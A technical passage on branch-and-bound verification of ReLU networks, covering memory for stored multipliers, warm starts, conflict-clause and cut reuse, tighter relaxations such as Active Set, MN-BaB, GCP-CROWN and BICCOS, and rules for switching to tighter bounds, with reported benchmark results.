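The verifier must store a separate solution for each open subproblem, including those outside the current batch, until it splits that subproblem. The table is for the network with 1,000 inputs and five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, assuming that each number takes four bytes and every ReLU is unstable. The last column is for 12,000 open subproblems, the limit in the 2020 verifier of Xu and colleagues.

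| Stored values | Per subproblem | All open subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: one ρ per ReLU | 20 kB | 240 MB |
| Lagrangian relaxation: μ and λ per ReLU | 40 kB | 480 MB |
| Slopes for f, and β for 30 splits | 20 kB | 240 MB |
| Slopes for the limits, shared within each layer | 80 kB | 960 MB |
| Separate slopes for every limit | 80 MB | 960 GB |

The split multipliers take almost no memory, because there is only one per split. Intermediate bounds can take more memory than the multipliers, since there are two per neuron, or 40 kB in this network. A verifier that keeps the root's intermediate bounds needs only one copy for the whole search, plus the changes for the neurons it has split. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2021 tests are of similar size. Base has 3,172 hidden neurons, so its decomposition multipliers take about 13 kB per subproblem. Deep has 6,756, so its multipliers take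 27 kB.

Solvers that add constraints to the triangle relaxation may need to store much more. De Palma and colleagues describe one such solver, Active Set, in their work on the convex barrier. It adds constraints in groups, each with one new multiplier per neuron in a layer and a mask marking which weights each constraint uses. Both must be stored, because the multipliers are useless without their masks. With one group per layer, the example network has 5,000 multipliers, which take 20 kB, and 5 million mask entries, which take 625 kB even at one bit each. Storing these for 12,000 open subproblems takes 7.7 GB.

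Active Set's time per iteration also grows with the number of added constraints. If each child inherited all of its parent's constraints and then added more, subproblems deeper in the tree would take longer to bound. A second solver in the same paper, Saddle Point, avoids this growth by storing only totals over the multipliers. But some of these totals include the intermediate bounds, so a child can't update them for tighter intermediate bounds without the individual multipliers.

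### How much inheritance helps

A one-pass method such as CROWN has no multipliers to improve, so it starts from scratch in every child. In the 2021 searches, the fast linear bounds timed out on more than half of the properties for each network, although they were much more competitive in tests on single bounds. De Palma and colleagues say the difference arises because these methods can't pass dual information from parent to child.

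That is plausible, but their comparison of bounding methods can't confirm it. The fast linear bounds were also looser to begin with and ignored the split conditions, which the dual solvers took into account. The comparison doesn't include the test needed to isolate inheritance, which is to run the same dual solver twice, starting every child from its parent's multipliers in one run and from CROWN's in the other.

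In the earlier comparison with fast linear bounds, the proximal iterations took only about a third of the time per subproblem on Base and half on Deep, so a warm start could have saved no more than that even if it had eliminated them all. Inheritance may therefore help more by giving tighter bounds after the same number of iterations, which reduces the size of the tree.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) timed a solver with and without warm starts in *E-Globe*, but for upper bounds. Their verifier gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN. To look for counterexamples, it solves a nonlinear program that represents every ReLU exactly. The program writes a ReLU's input as z = p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so p is the ReLU's output. Any feasible solution corresponds to an actual network input, so its objective value is an upper bound on the minimum.

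E-Globe uses an interior-point solver, which solves a system of equations at each step. After a split, it starts from the parent's solution and multipliers and changes only the few equations that involve the split neuron. In a test on one example over five rounds of splitting, this was 2 to 5 times faster than starting from scratch. Li and colleagues mention speedups of up to an order of magnitude, but this test doesn't show speedups that large.

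Even with warm starts, E-Globe solves the program in only some subproblems. On ten MNIST images with ε = 0.1, a solve took an average of 1.36 seconds, about as long as computing 12 lower bounds with α-CROWN. The verifier therefore computes a set number of lower bounds before each new solve.

E-Globe also uses the solution to choose splits. It records which ReLUs are active at that solution and scores splits higher if they agree with this pattern. On one hard example, the lower bound rose faster with this rule than with the splitting rule of De Palma and colleagues, most clearly after about 200 rounds.

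### Reusing conflicts from earlier searches

Each set of multipliers belongs to a single subproblem, but the same conflict clauses can be reused throughout a search and in later searches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* adds clause reuse to an existing verifier, Marabou. After computing bounds for a subproblem, Marabou passes the known ReLU states to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the solver finds that the subproblem contradicts a stored clause, Marabou closes the subproblem. The solver may also deduce the state of another ReLU, which then needs no split.

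The table gives average times for two kinds of task.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest safe perturbation of an MNIST image | 315.6 s, 160 of 1,000 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved |
| Verifying a spacecraft controller by splitting the input region | 84.1 s, 489 of 491 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved |

In the first task, the verifier tries several perturbation sizes and, at each one, reuses clauses only from attempts at larger sizes. It recorded about 107 clauses per image, but they closed a subproblem or settled a ReLU only about eight times, possibly because long clauses rarely match a later subproblem.

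In the second task, Marabou halves the input region whenever it runs out of time, and both halves inherit all the clauses learned so far. The two unsolved problems had a limit of 1,200 seconds each, so they account for at most 5 of the 40 seconds saved. The test left out 189 other problems that needed no input splitting, and reusing clauses would not have helped with those.

Reuse helped much less on a third task, finding a small set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later search could use. For those 70, the final sets averaged 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without. During the first 20 seconds, the version with reuse was sometimes slightly behind because recording clauses took time.

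## Relaxations tighter than the triangle

The triangle relaxation constrains each ReLU's output using only the value of that ReLU's input a, regardless of which network inputs produced that value or what neighbouring ReLUs output at the same time. Even an exact solution of its linear program therefore gives −0.5 for the two-input network, whose true minimum is 0.5. Several methods add constraints to close part of this gap. Each constraint adds time to every subproblem that uses it, so the break-even rule applies here too.

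### What the triangle leaves out

The linear program reached −0.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it set both ReLU outputs to 1.5 instead of their true value of 1. The triangle allows a1 = 1 and h1 = 1.5 because this point lies three quarters of the way along the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). But a1 is −2 only at x1 = x2 = −1, and 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1. The point three quarters of the way from the first input to the second is x1 = x2 = 0.5, not x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but the triangle doesn't require the inputs to be averaged in the same way as the ReLU's values.

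Two other upper limits on the first ReLU take its inputs into account:

h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1.

If the ReLU is active, it outputs x1 + x2, and neither input is more than 1. If it is inactive, it outputs 0, and neither x1 + 1 nor x2 + 1 is negative. In the same way, h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Therefore

h1 + h2 ≤ (x2 + 1) + (1 − x2) = 2,

and f ≥ 0.5. This is the exact minimum, so one bound at the root replaces the five that the search needed before. The triangle's upper line for h1 is (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, the average of the two new limits, so the smaller of them is never above it.

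### A neuron together with its inputs

Anderson and colleagues generalised these limits to any neuron in 2020. Their relaxation has a variable z for each unstable ReLU, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose the neuron computes a = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b. For each of its inputs, let L be the end of the input's range that makes its term smallest, and U the end that makes it largest. Then for any subset of the inputs,

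h ≤ (sum of w·(x − L·(1 − z)) over the subset) + z·(b + sum of w·U over the other inputs).

For z = 1, this inequality replaces the terms outside the subset with their largest values. For z = 0, it bounds the output, which is 0, above by a sum of non-negative numbers. The relaxation lets z take any value from 0 to 1. For the first neuron in the example, the subset {x1} gives h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and {x2} gives h1 ≤ x2 + 1.

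A neuron with n inputs has 2^n subsets of inputs, so no solver can include every constraint for a neuron with 1,000 inputs. But it's easy to find the constraint that a proposed solution violates most, because each input can be considered separately. An input belongs in the subset if w·x is less than w·(L·(1 − z) + U·z). At the linear program's solution, z is 0.75 for both neurons. For the first neuron, the threshold is 0.5, so x2 = 0 goes into the subset and x1 = 1 stays out. This gives h1 ≤ x2 + 1, which limits h1 to 1 at this solution, below the proposed value of 1.5. The same test gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2, and together these two constraints raise the bound to 0.5.

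The new constraints should be added to those of the triangle. De Palma and colleagues point out that the original formulation uses only the ranges of a neuron's direct inputs, so the limits it implies for a are interval bounds. In their example network, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each, this formulation gives a lower bound of −1.286, while the triangle with better intermediate bounds gives −1.227. Their version includes both sets of constraints.

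### Active Set and Saddle Point

A simplex solver can add violated constraints and solve the linear program again, but this is slow for the reasons given earlier. De Palma and colleagues instead designed two dual solvers that run on a GPU.

Active Set starts from Big-M, a dual solver for the triangle relaxation. It then finds the most violated constraint for every neuron, gives each a multiplier that starts at zero, and continues with supergradient steps. In the paper's tests, it added two constraints per neuron every 450 iterations, up to seven. Each constraint has a mask that sets the weights the constraint doesn't use to zero. For a convolution, the mask can differ at every position in the image. Standard GPU routines don't support this, so the team had to write its own.

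Saddle Point considers all the constraints but limits the total size of each neuron's multipliers. In every iteration it finds the constraint that the current point violates most and moves the multipliers a small step towards putting the whole permitted total on that constraint. De Palma and colleagues set the limits by a rule of thumb. The limits may exclude the best multipliers, so the final bound can be looser than the relaxation allows.

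The first experiment compared the solvers on single bounds, for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and ε = 5/255. The baseline used Gurobi to solve the triangle linear program, added the most violated constraint for each neuron, and solved it again. After 600 iterations, Active Set gave better bounds on average than this baseline, in about a twentieth of the time. It was also faster and gave tighter bounds when both ran on a CPU, so the advantage doesn't come only from the GPU. Saddle Point rarely improved on Big-M in short runs but came close to Active Set in long ones.

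### How many iterations to run

De Palma and colleagues then ran complete searches with different numbers of iterations. They tested 100 properties for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks on an Nvidia Titan Xp, with a limit of one hour per property. The table gives average times and average numbers of subproblems. In every row except the first, the verifier used a looser method on subproblems it classified as easy.

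| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, 180 iterations | 827 s, 68,582 | 534 s, 35,877 | 253 s, 9,347 |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s, 10,449 | 163 s, 2,402 | 200 s, 2,710 |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s, 4,806 | 181 s, 1,404 | 148 s, 1,062 |
| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s, 7,485 | 286 s, 1,635 | 251 s, 1,119 |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 382 s, 5,673 | 417 s, 1,901 | 541 s, 2,552 |
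| Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 435 s, 4,860 | 403 s, 1,703 | 483 s, 1,444 |
| Gurobi, one cut per neuron | 949 s, 1,572 | 762 s, 514 | 800 s, 392 |

Using a relaxation tighter than the triangle clearly helped. In a separate run with 100 iterations of Active Set on every subproblem, the average number of subproblems on Wide was 19 times smaller than with Big-M, while each took about six times as long. On Deep, there were only 4.1 times fewer subproblems and each took 3.6 times as long, so the average time fell by just 10%.

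Raising the number of iterations from 100 to 600 made each subproblem take about 1.9 times as long on all three networks. The number of subproblems fell by a factor of 2.2 on Base, 1.7 on Wide and 2.6 on Deep. Verification with 600 iterations was therefore faster on Base and Deep and slower on Wide, consistent with the break-even rule. It saved 55 seconds on Base and 52 on Deep, but one fewer timeout could account for up to 36 seconds of each saving. According to De Palma and colleagues, 600 iterations helped with the harder properties and slowed down the easier ones.

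On every network, the search took longer with 1,650 iterations than with 600. It also bounded more subproblems, although a tighter method would normally need fewer. The number probably rose because the verifier chose between methods by comparing how much computation each required, so it used the slower setting less often and left more subproblems to Big-M.

Gurobi had by far the smallest trees but the longest times. On Base, it timed out on 15% of the properties, and these unfinished searches make its average tree look smaller. The comparison is fairer on Deep, where Gurobi and Active Set with 100 iterations both timed out on 2%. Gurobi's tree was 6.9 times smaller there, but each subproblem took 28 times as long (2.0 seconds instead of 0.07), so the search took four times as long overall.

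The team also gave Gurobi the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and let it add the same kind of constraints. Gurobi bounded an average of only 226 subproblems per property on Base and timed out on 82% of the properties.

### Several neurons at once

Anderson's relaxation combines a neuron's inputs but still bounds only one output at a time. A *multi-neuron constraint* limits several outputs together. In the example, a1 + a2 = 2·x1 and a1 − a2 = 2·x2 are both between −2 and 2. The possible pairs (a1, a2) therefore form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), whereas separate limits for the two neurons allow the whole square, including (2, 2). The sum h1 + h2 is largest at a corner of the diamond, so

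h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

Ferrari and colleagues use such constraints in MN-BaB, taking them from the method behind PRIMA. Solving a linear program with all of these constraints in every subproblem would be slow, so MN-BaB gives each one a non-negative multiplier γ and adds it during back-substitution, just before replacing the ReLU outputs with lines. For the example,

f ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + γ·(h1 + h2 − 2).

With the usual upper lines, the bound is γ − 0.5 for γ up to 1, so it rises from −0.5 at γ = 0 to the exact value of 0.5 at γ = 1. When γ exceeds 1, the outputs have positive weights, so the verifier switches to the lower lines and the bound falls again. MN-BaB optimises γ together with the slopes and split multipliers, and also uses the values of γ to choose splits.

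Ferrari and colleagues measured how many subproblems the search needed to prove the same lower bound with and without the constraints. The constraints reduced this number by two to three orders of magnitude on both of their ResNet6 networks, but reduced the time by much less. The table shows the share of 100 images proved robust and the average time, using BaBSR's splitting score on an RTX 2080 Ti.

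| Network and search | Without multi-neuron constraints | With them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A, no splitting | 30%, 0.4 s | 39%, 13.2 s |
| ResNet6-A, splitting | 42%, 247.1 s | 47%, 212.8 s |
| ResNet6-B, no splitting | 58%, 0.7 s | 61%, 4.1 s |
| ResNet6-B, splitting | 61%, 78.3 s | 63%, 65.5 s |

Timeouts keep much of the gain from showing in the average time. An attack failed on 75% of the images for ResNet6-A, and 28% of all images were still undecided even with the constraints. If each of these used the full 600 seconds, they account for at least 168 of the 212.8 seconds. The extra work per subproblem must also have cancelled a large part of the reduction in tree size, because a verifier that needed a hundredth as many subproblems and spent the same time on each would have resolved many more images.

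A tighter relaxation adds time even when a looser one would be enough. In the rows without splitting, adding the constraints on ResNet6-B took about six times as long and proved three more images. Splitting without the constraints also proved 61% but took 78 seconds on average, so tightening the root was a much faster way to reach the same result.

MN-BaB did best on larger networks and on those that training had made less easy to verify. On ResNet8-A, which has one more residual block than ResNet6-B, it verified 23% of the images in an average of 371 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 18% in 497 seconds. On ResNet6-B, both verified 67%, but MN-BaB took 38 seconds instead of 106. These runs used all of MN-BaB's features, including its splitting rule, so the constraints alone don't account for the difference. On the small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, β-CROWN verified slightly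 more images.

### Constraints for a few neurons, only at the root

A verifier can limit the extra computation by generating multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, does this in the Marabou verifier. It picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from a splitting rule, because the neurons most worth splitting are often those with the loosest relaxations. For d neurons it considers 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations of signs, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

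To tighten each constraint, the method tries every combination of active and inactive states for the chosen neurons, bounds each case separately, and keeps the loosest result. This works like a small search tree, but the verifier doesn't have to add its branches to the main search. Linear programs then use the constraints to tighten the bounds on the network's other neurons. The verifier repeats the process up to ten times at the root and uses DeepPoly in every later subproblem.

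The tests covered 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, using dual-core machines with 4 GB of memory and a time limit of 14,100 seconds. The average times include only the queries that each version solved.

| Networks | DeepPoly only | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, 100 queries | 97, 129 s | 100, 67 s | 40, 5,003 s |
| 8 layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, 100 queries | 33, 501 s | 98, 294 s | 0 |
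| All six networks, 344 queries | 202, 751 s | 301, 619 s | 94, 4,622 s |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to 0. The eight-layer network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries, so the overall gain depends heavily on one benchmark. Generating constraints for nearly all neurons took so long that Marabou solved fewer than half as many queries as with DeepPoly alone. The exception was a network with multiplication and softmax operations, where Marabou solved all 36 queries with constraints for nearly all neurons and 29 with constraints for a few. Dozens of easy queries took longer with constraints for a few neurons than with DeepPoly alone, because the extra work at the root was unnecessary.

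### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

A constraint can also connect neurons in different layers. Integer-programming solvers have general methods for generating such constraints, called cuts. Because the variables z must be 0 or 1 in a real solution, the cuts exclude some of the fractional values that the relaxation allows.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that leading verifiers could time out on problems that an integer-programming solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without splitting. Its method, GCP-CROWN, adds that solver's cuts to the calculation of backward linear bounds. Each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, and its terms enter the calculation at every layer where its variables occur. The solver only generates cuts, with its own splitting turned off. It runs on the CPU while the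 GPU continues the search, so neither has to wait for the other.

Ordinary back-substitution has no variable z, so GCP-CROWN has to reintroduce it. The triangle's upper line is a combination of two constraints, h ≤ u·z and h ≤ a − l·(1 − z), weighted so that z cancels. If a cut adds another term in z, the weights have to change for z to cancel, which changes the slope of the upper line.

Suppose the verifier has a cut z2 ≥ 1 in the subproblem a1 ≥ 0 of the example. Adding β·(1 − z2) to f gives the upper line for the second ReLU a slope of (2 + β)/4. At β = 0 the slope is 0.5 and the bound is −0.5, as before. At β = 2 the slope is 1, so the line is h2 ≤ a2, and

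f ≥ 2.5 − a1 − a2 = 2.5 − 2·x1 ≥ 0.5.

The cut therefore closes this subproblem without a split on a2.

Zhang and colleagues report that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in less than 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many properties as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

### Cuts from closed subproblems

On very large networks, the integer-programming solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) instead derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Its method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. If the verifier closes a subproblem that fixes two neurons as inactive (z1 = z3 = 0), no counterexample can have both inactive, which gives the cut z1 + z3 ≥ 1. This is the linear form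 of a conflict clause. It can tighten the bound even where the verifier has split neither neuron, because it also rules out fractional values such as z1 = z3 = 0.4.

However, such cuts are often useless within the tree that produced them. In the two-input network, closing a1 < 0 gives the cut z1 ≥ 1, but the only open subproblem already satisfies it because a1 ≥ 0 there. A second tree that splits on a2 first would close a2 < 0 and give z2 ≥ 1, the cut that closed the subproblem above. BICCOS therefore starts by growing several shallow trees, shares the cuts among them, and continues with only one. In this network, using two trees would require computing six bounds instead of five, but in a larger search the same cut can apply to thousands of later subproblems.

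BICCOS also tries to shorten its cuts. It drops up to half of the splits in a closed subproblem, choosing those that raised the bound least and whose multipliers are zero, and recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the remaining splits give a stronger cut. On hard problems, shortening cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds in total, and growing the extra trees adds another 2 to 10.

Zhou and colleagues ran all three methods on an Nvidia H100 with 24 CPU cores. The table shows the share of properties proved, the average time, and the average number of subproblems for hard properties that needed splitting. The BICCOS version shown also uses cuts from the integer-programming solver when the network is small enough.

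| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s, 63,810 | 48.5%, 4.8 s, 28,559 | 49.0%, 4.3 s, 9,903 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s, 18,106 | 49.0%, 10.1 s, 17,310 | 54.5%, 17.8 s, 12,783 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%, 0.8 s, 1,566 | 54.5%, 3.8 s, 18,271 | 56.0%, 5.2 s, 10,060 |
| oval22 | 66.7%, 23.3 s, 36,299 | 83.3%, 32.1 s, 13,182 | 86.7%, 59.8 s, 20,938 |
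| cifar100 | 59.5%, 15.5 s, 1,886 | 59.5%, 19.3 s, 1,884 | 62.5%, 13.6 s, 1,216 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5%, 28.9 s, 907 | 67.0%, 31.6 s, 809 | 70.0%, 16.3 s, 874 |

As with Clip-and-Verify, proving additional hard properties can raise a method's averages. This probably explains why β-CROWN has the smallest average tree on CNN-A-Mix-4, where it proved the fewest properties. On CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS proved the most properties yet needed the fewest subproblems on average. Without the solver's cuts, it averaged 18,614 subproblems there, less than a third of β-CROWN's average.

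On cifar100, whose networks have millions of parameters, the integer-programming solver returned no cuts. GCP-CROWN therefore searched almost the same trees as β-CROWN and took about 4 seconds longer, a rough measure of the overhead of calling the solver. BICCOS still produced about 146 cuts per hard property and proved six more properties than β-CROWN in less time. On tinyimagenet, its average time fell by 43% even though the trees for hard properties were only 4% smaller, so smaller trees cannot explain the whole speedup.

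### Semidefinite bounds

Products of variables can express dependencies that linear constraints miss. A ReLU output is either 0 or equal to its input, so h² = h·a. Adding these equations for both neurons of the example and rearranging gives

(h1 + h2 − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

So h1 + h2 is at most x1 + √2, or about 2.41, and f is at least 0.09. This proves the property at the root, although the bound is looser than the 0.5 from Anderson's constraints.

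A *semidefinite relaxation* applies this reasoning to a whole network. It replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. It then requires that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when expanded and written with the new variables, is never negative. De Palma and colleagues note that this relaxation can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer. But the matrix has a row and a column for every input and hidden neuron. Base has 3,072 inputs and 3,172 hidden neurons, so its matrix would have about 39 million entries per subproblem, compared with at most 3,172 slopes for a backward linear bound.

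SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2025) uses semidefinite reasoning to derive a linear bound for a whole layer, with one extra parameter per layer, and then applies ordinary back-substitution. This avoids the matrix variable of a standard semidefinite relaxation.

Suppose the inputs to 100 neurons form a vector a with Euclidean length at most 1, and let h be the vector of outputs. Each input is between −1 and 1, so adding the triangles' upper lines shows that the outputs sum to at most half the sum of the inputs plus 50. The equations hᵢ² = hᵢaᵢ imply that h − a/2 has the same length as a/2, which is at most 0.5. The 100 entries of h − a/2 therefore sum to at most 5, so the outputs sum to at most half the sum of the inputs plus 5. For n neurons, this constant is √n times smaller than the one from the triangles.

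The improvement depends on the limit on the vector's length, so it suits perturbations whose length is limited. If each of the 100 inputs can vary independently between −1 and 1, the vector's length can reach 10, and the constant is 50 again.

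## Switching to tighter bounds on hard subproblems

Most verifiers use one bounding method throughout a search. A tight method may be worth its extra time on a hard property, but a few splits with loose bounds are enough for an easy one. *Stratified bounding* uses a fast method first and a tighter one only on subproblems that the verifier classifies as hard. The verifier has to classify a subproblem before the size of the tree below it is known.

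### Comparing two estimated trees

In their work on the convex barrier, De Palma and colleagues combined Big-M, their fast dual solver for the triangle relaxation, with Active Set, which adds tighter constraints. The verifier chooses between them in four steps:

1. At the root, it runs both methods and records d, the amount by which the tight bound exceeds the fast one.
2. After each split, it updates i, a moving average of the rise in the bound from parent to child along the current path.
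3. Before bounding a subproblem, it puts the parent's bound, d and i into the tree-size formula, and estimates how many subproblems each method would need from there on.
4. If the ratio of the two estimates exceeds c, a rough figure for how many times as long the tight method takes, it marks the subproblem as hard and uses the tight method for everything below it too.

In this example, d = 0.3 and c = 6, which is about the ratio between Active Set and Big-M on the Wide network. Two subproblems each have a parent with a bound of −0.6, but splits have been raising the bound faster on one path than on the other. One unit of time is the time it takes to compute a fast bound.

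| | Easy subproblem | Hard subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain per split | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Estimated tree, fast method | 31 | 127 |
| Estimated tree, tight method | 7 | 15 |
| Ratio | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Time with the fast method | 31 | 127 |
| Time with the tight method | 42 | 90 |
| Choice | fast | tight |

In a large tree the ratio is close to 2^(d/i), so the choice depends almost entirely on i. With these numbers, the verifier switches once the average gain falls below about 0.116. The parent's bound matters only when it is close to zero. If that bound is −0.1 and i is 0.1, the ratio is only 3, so the verifier stays with the fast method. In this case the formula gives a negative size for the tight method's tree, so an implementation has to count any size below 1 as 1.

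De Palma and colleagues compared this scheme with 100 iterations of Active Set on every subproblem. The table gives average times and numbers of subproblems.

| Network | Active Set only | Big-M, then Active Set |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 422.3 s, 9,472 | 415.2 s, 10,449 |
| Wide | 169.7 s, 1,873 | 163.0 s, 2,402 |
| Deep | 227.3 s, 2,302 | 199.7 s, 2,710 |

Stratified bounding reduced the average time by 2% on Base, 4% on Wide and 12% on Deep. Excluding timeouts, whose share didn't change, the savings were about 4%, 11% and 18%. Judging by the average times per subproblem, the verifier used Big-M for only about 15% of the subproblems on Base, 30% on Wide and 35% on Deep.

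The benchmark may understate the benefit. Its designers used binary search to choose perturbation sizes that made each problem reasonably difficult for an older verifier. De Palma and colleagues say in their paper on Lagrangian decomposition that this excluded the properties every method proves easily. A fast method saves the most time on those properties.

### The best depth for the switch

The rule compares using the tight method everywhere below a subproblem with not using it there at all. In the hard example, starting with the fast method and switching partway down would be better. The table shows the total time for each possible switching depth, where depth 0 is the top of the subtree.

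| Depth of the switch | Fast bounds | Tight bounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 85 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 75 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 55 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 111 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 223 |
| Never | 127 | 0 | 127 |

At depths 0 to 2, even the tight bound is negative and the verifier has to split anyway, so it may as well use the fast method. At depth 3 the tight bound reaches zero and closes all eight subproblems. Switching at depth 5 takes longer than never switching, because the verifier computes 32 tight bounds on subproblems that one more split would have closed.

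A verifier could get close to the best result by computing the fast bound first, and computing the tight one only when the fast bound is within d of zero. In the example, this takes 7 units for the first three levels and 7 for each of the eight subproblems at depth 3, or 63 in total. The advantage would be smaller in practice. Active Set starts from the parent's multipliers, so tight bounds computed high in the tree also help with the subproblems below. The depth at which tight bounds start to close subproblems also varies from branch to branch.

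### Adding iterations when splitting slows down

With a dual solver, the verifier can tighten its bounds by running the same method for longer. One simple approach is to fix the number of iterations near the point where the root's bound stops rising quickly. De Palma and colleagues instead let BaDNB, the verifier from their paper on Lagrangian decomposition, raise the number during the search, because splits tend to gain less further down the tree. BaDNB has a list of settings with more and more iterations, and moves to the next one when

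i < d · t_now / t_next.

Here i is the average gain per split on the path to the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch, d is the extra tightness from the next setting, and t_now and t_next are the running times of the two settings. If going from 100 to 200 iterations raises the bound by 0.06 and doubles the time, BaDNB switches once the average gain per split is below 0.03.

BaDNB's rule switches to tighter bounds later than a comparison of tree sizes would, because it compares gains per unit of time and does not account for each split doubling the number of subproblems. In a large complete tree, doubling the time per subproblem is worthwhile as soon as i is below d, which is 0.06 here. At i = 0.04, the extra iterations would make the tree 2.8 times smaller for twice the time per subproblem, but BaDNB would not yet use them. Switching later may help when many branches close early,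 because the complete-tree formula then exaggerates the benefit of tightening.

The next table compares BaDNB with the earlier run that used 100 iterations throughout. Both kept the root's intermediate bounds and used the same splitting rule.

| Network | Fixed iterations | Adaptive iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 329.46 s, 97,219 subproblems, 7% timeouts | 309.30 s, 38,497 subproblems, 7% timeouts |
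| Wide | 230.30 s, 43,953 subproblems, 6% timeouts | 165.54 s, 11,259 subproblems, 4% timeouts |
| Deep | 11.41 s, 534 subproblems, no timeouts | 10.50 s, 368 subproblems, no timeouts |

The average time fell by 6% on Base, 28% on Wide and 8% on Deep. The paper's text gives a 40% reduction for Wide, possibly because the fixed version took 39% longer than the adaptive one. The number of subproblems on Wide fell by a factor of 3.9, but each took 2.8 times as long.

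Two properties probably account for almost all of the time saved on Wide. Timeouts contribute 216 seconds of the 230.30-second average with fixed iterations and 144 seconds of the 165.54-second average with adaptive ones. The rest of the average rose from about 14 to 22 seconds, as we would expect if the adaptive version took about six minutes each on two properties that the fixed version could not finish in an hour, and the same time as before on the others.

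### How the estimates go wrong

Both rules rely on a moving average, which can react too slowly or too quickly. After each split, the new average is w times the latest gain plus (1 − w) times the old average. Suppose the average is 0.1, the next two splits gain 0.05 and 0.03, and every later one gains 0.02. If BaDNB's threshold is 0.03, the average falls below it after the second gain of 0.02 with w = 0.5, but only after the eighth with w = 0.2. The switch with w = 0.2 therefore comes six splits later, when the lowest level of a complete tree has 64 times as many subproblems.

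A large w makes the average sensitive to a single bad split. If the average is 0.05 and the next split gains nothing, the average drops to 0.025 with w = 0.5, which triggers the switch, but only to 0.04 with w = 0.2.

The tree-size rule can fail badly on the two-input network. Suppose the fast method uses the crude relaxation with a flat upper limit, and the tight method uses the one with a sloping line. At the root, the fast method gives a bound of −1.5 and the tight method gives −0.5, so d = 1. After the first split, the fast method's bound for a1 ≥ 0 is still −1.5. If the moving average starts from this gain of zero, the formula predicts an infinitely large tree for the fast method, and the verifier switches to the tight method for any value of c. But the next split closes both children with either method, so the tight method saves nothing.

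The gap of 1 measured at the root has also disappeared by then. BaDNB instead measures d in the first subproblem it reaches at depth 4, so the result reflects some splits. However, that is only one of up to 16 subproblems at that depth, and its d may not suit the others or those further down. A verifier could repeat the measurement during the search. If a tight bound takes six times as long as a fast one, running both on one subproblem in every 100 would add only about 6% to the bounding time.

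The value of c can be wrong too. A verifier might take c = 10 from timings of single bounds, which leave out the work both methods share, when the true ratio is 4. The tree-size rule would then delay switching until the average gain was below about 0.3·d, although switching would already be worthwhile at 0.5·d.

### Passing subproblems to exact solvers

Xu and colleagues' 2020 verifier switches from optimised slopes to linear programming without estimating any gains. Xu and colleagues wanted to use linear programs only when the fast method was stuck, either because splitting no longer improved the bounds or because no unstable ReLUs were left. However, their algorithm switches when it reaches the limit of 12,000 open subproblems. The linear programs use the intermediate bounds that the verifier has already computed.

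The switch comes late. At the older verifier's rate of about 0.9 seconds per linear program, solving 12,000 programs on one core would take about three hours, but the tests had a one-hour limit. To finish in time, the verifier has to close whole branches at once, so after each success it tries the parent subproblem.

If the parent's other child is a single open subproblem, testing the parent takes about as long as testing that child directly and is less likely to succeed, because the parent's relaxation is looser. Testing the parent helps most when the other child has many open subproblems below it. If there are 50, one successful test closes them all and saves about 45 seconds.

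Many searches never reached the limit. On average, the easy Base problems needed 2,589 branches and the Deep problems needed 1,439. Split multipliers later made the search complete without linear programs, so an exact solver is now useful only where it is faster.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can give the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, according to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition. The solver runs its own branch and bound on a program with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. Before calling the solver, α,β-CROWN tightens the intermediate bounds with optimised slopes, which can make more ReLUs stable and so reduce the number of binary variables.

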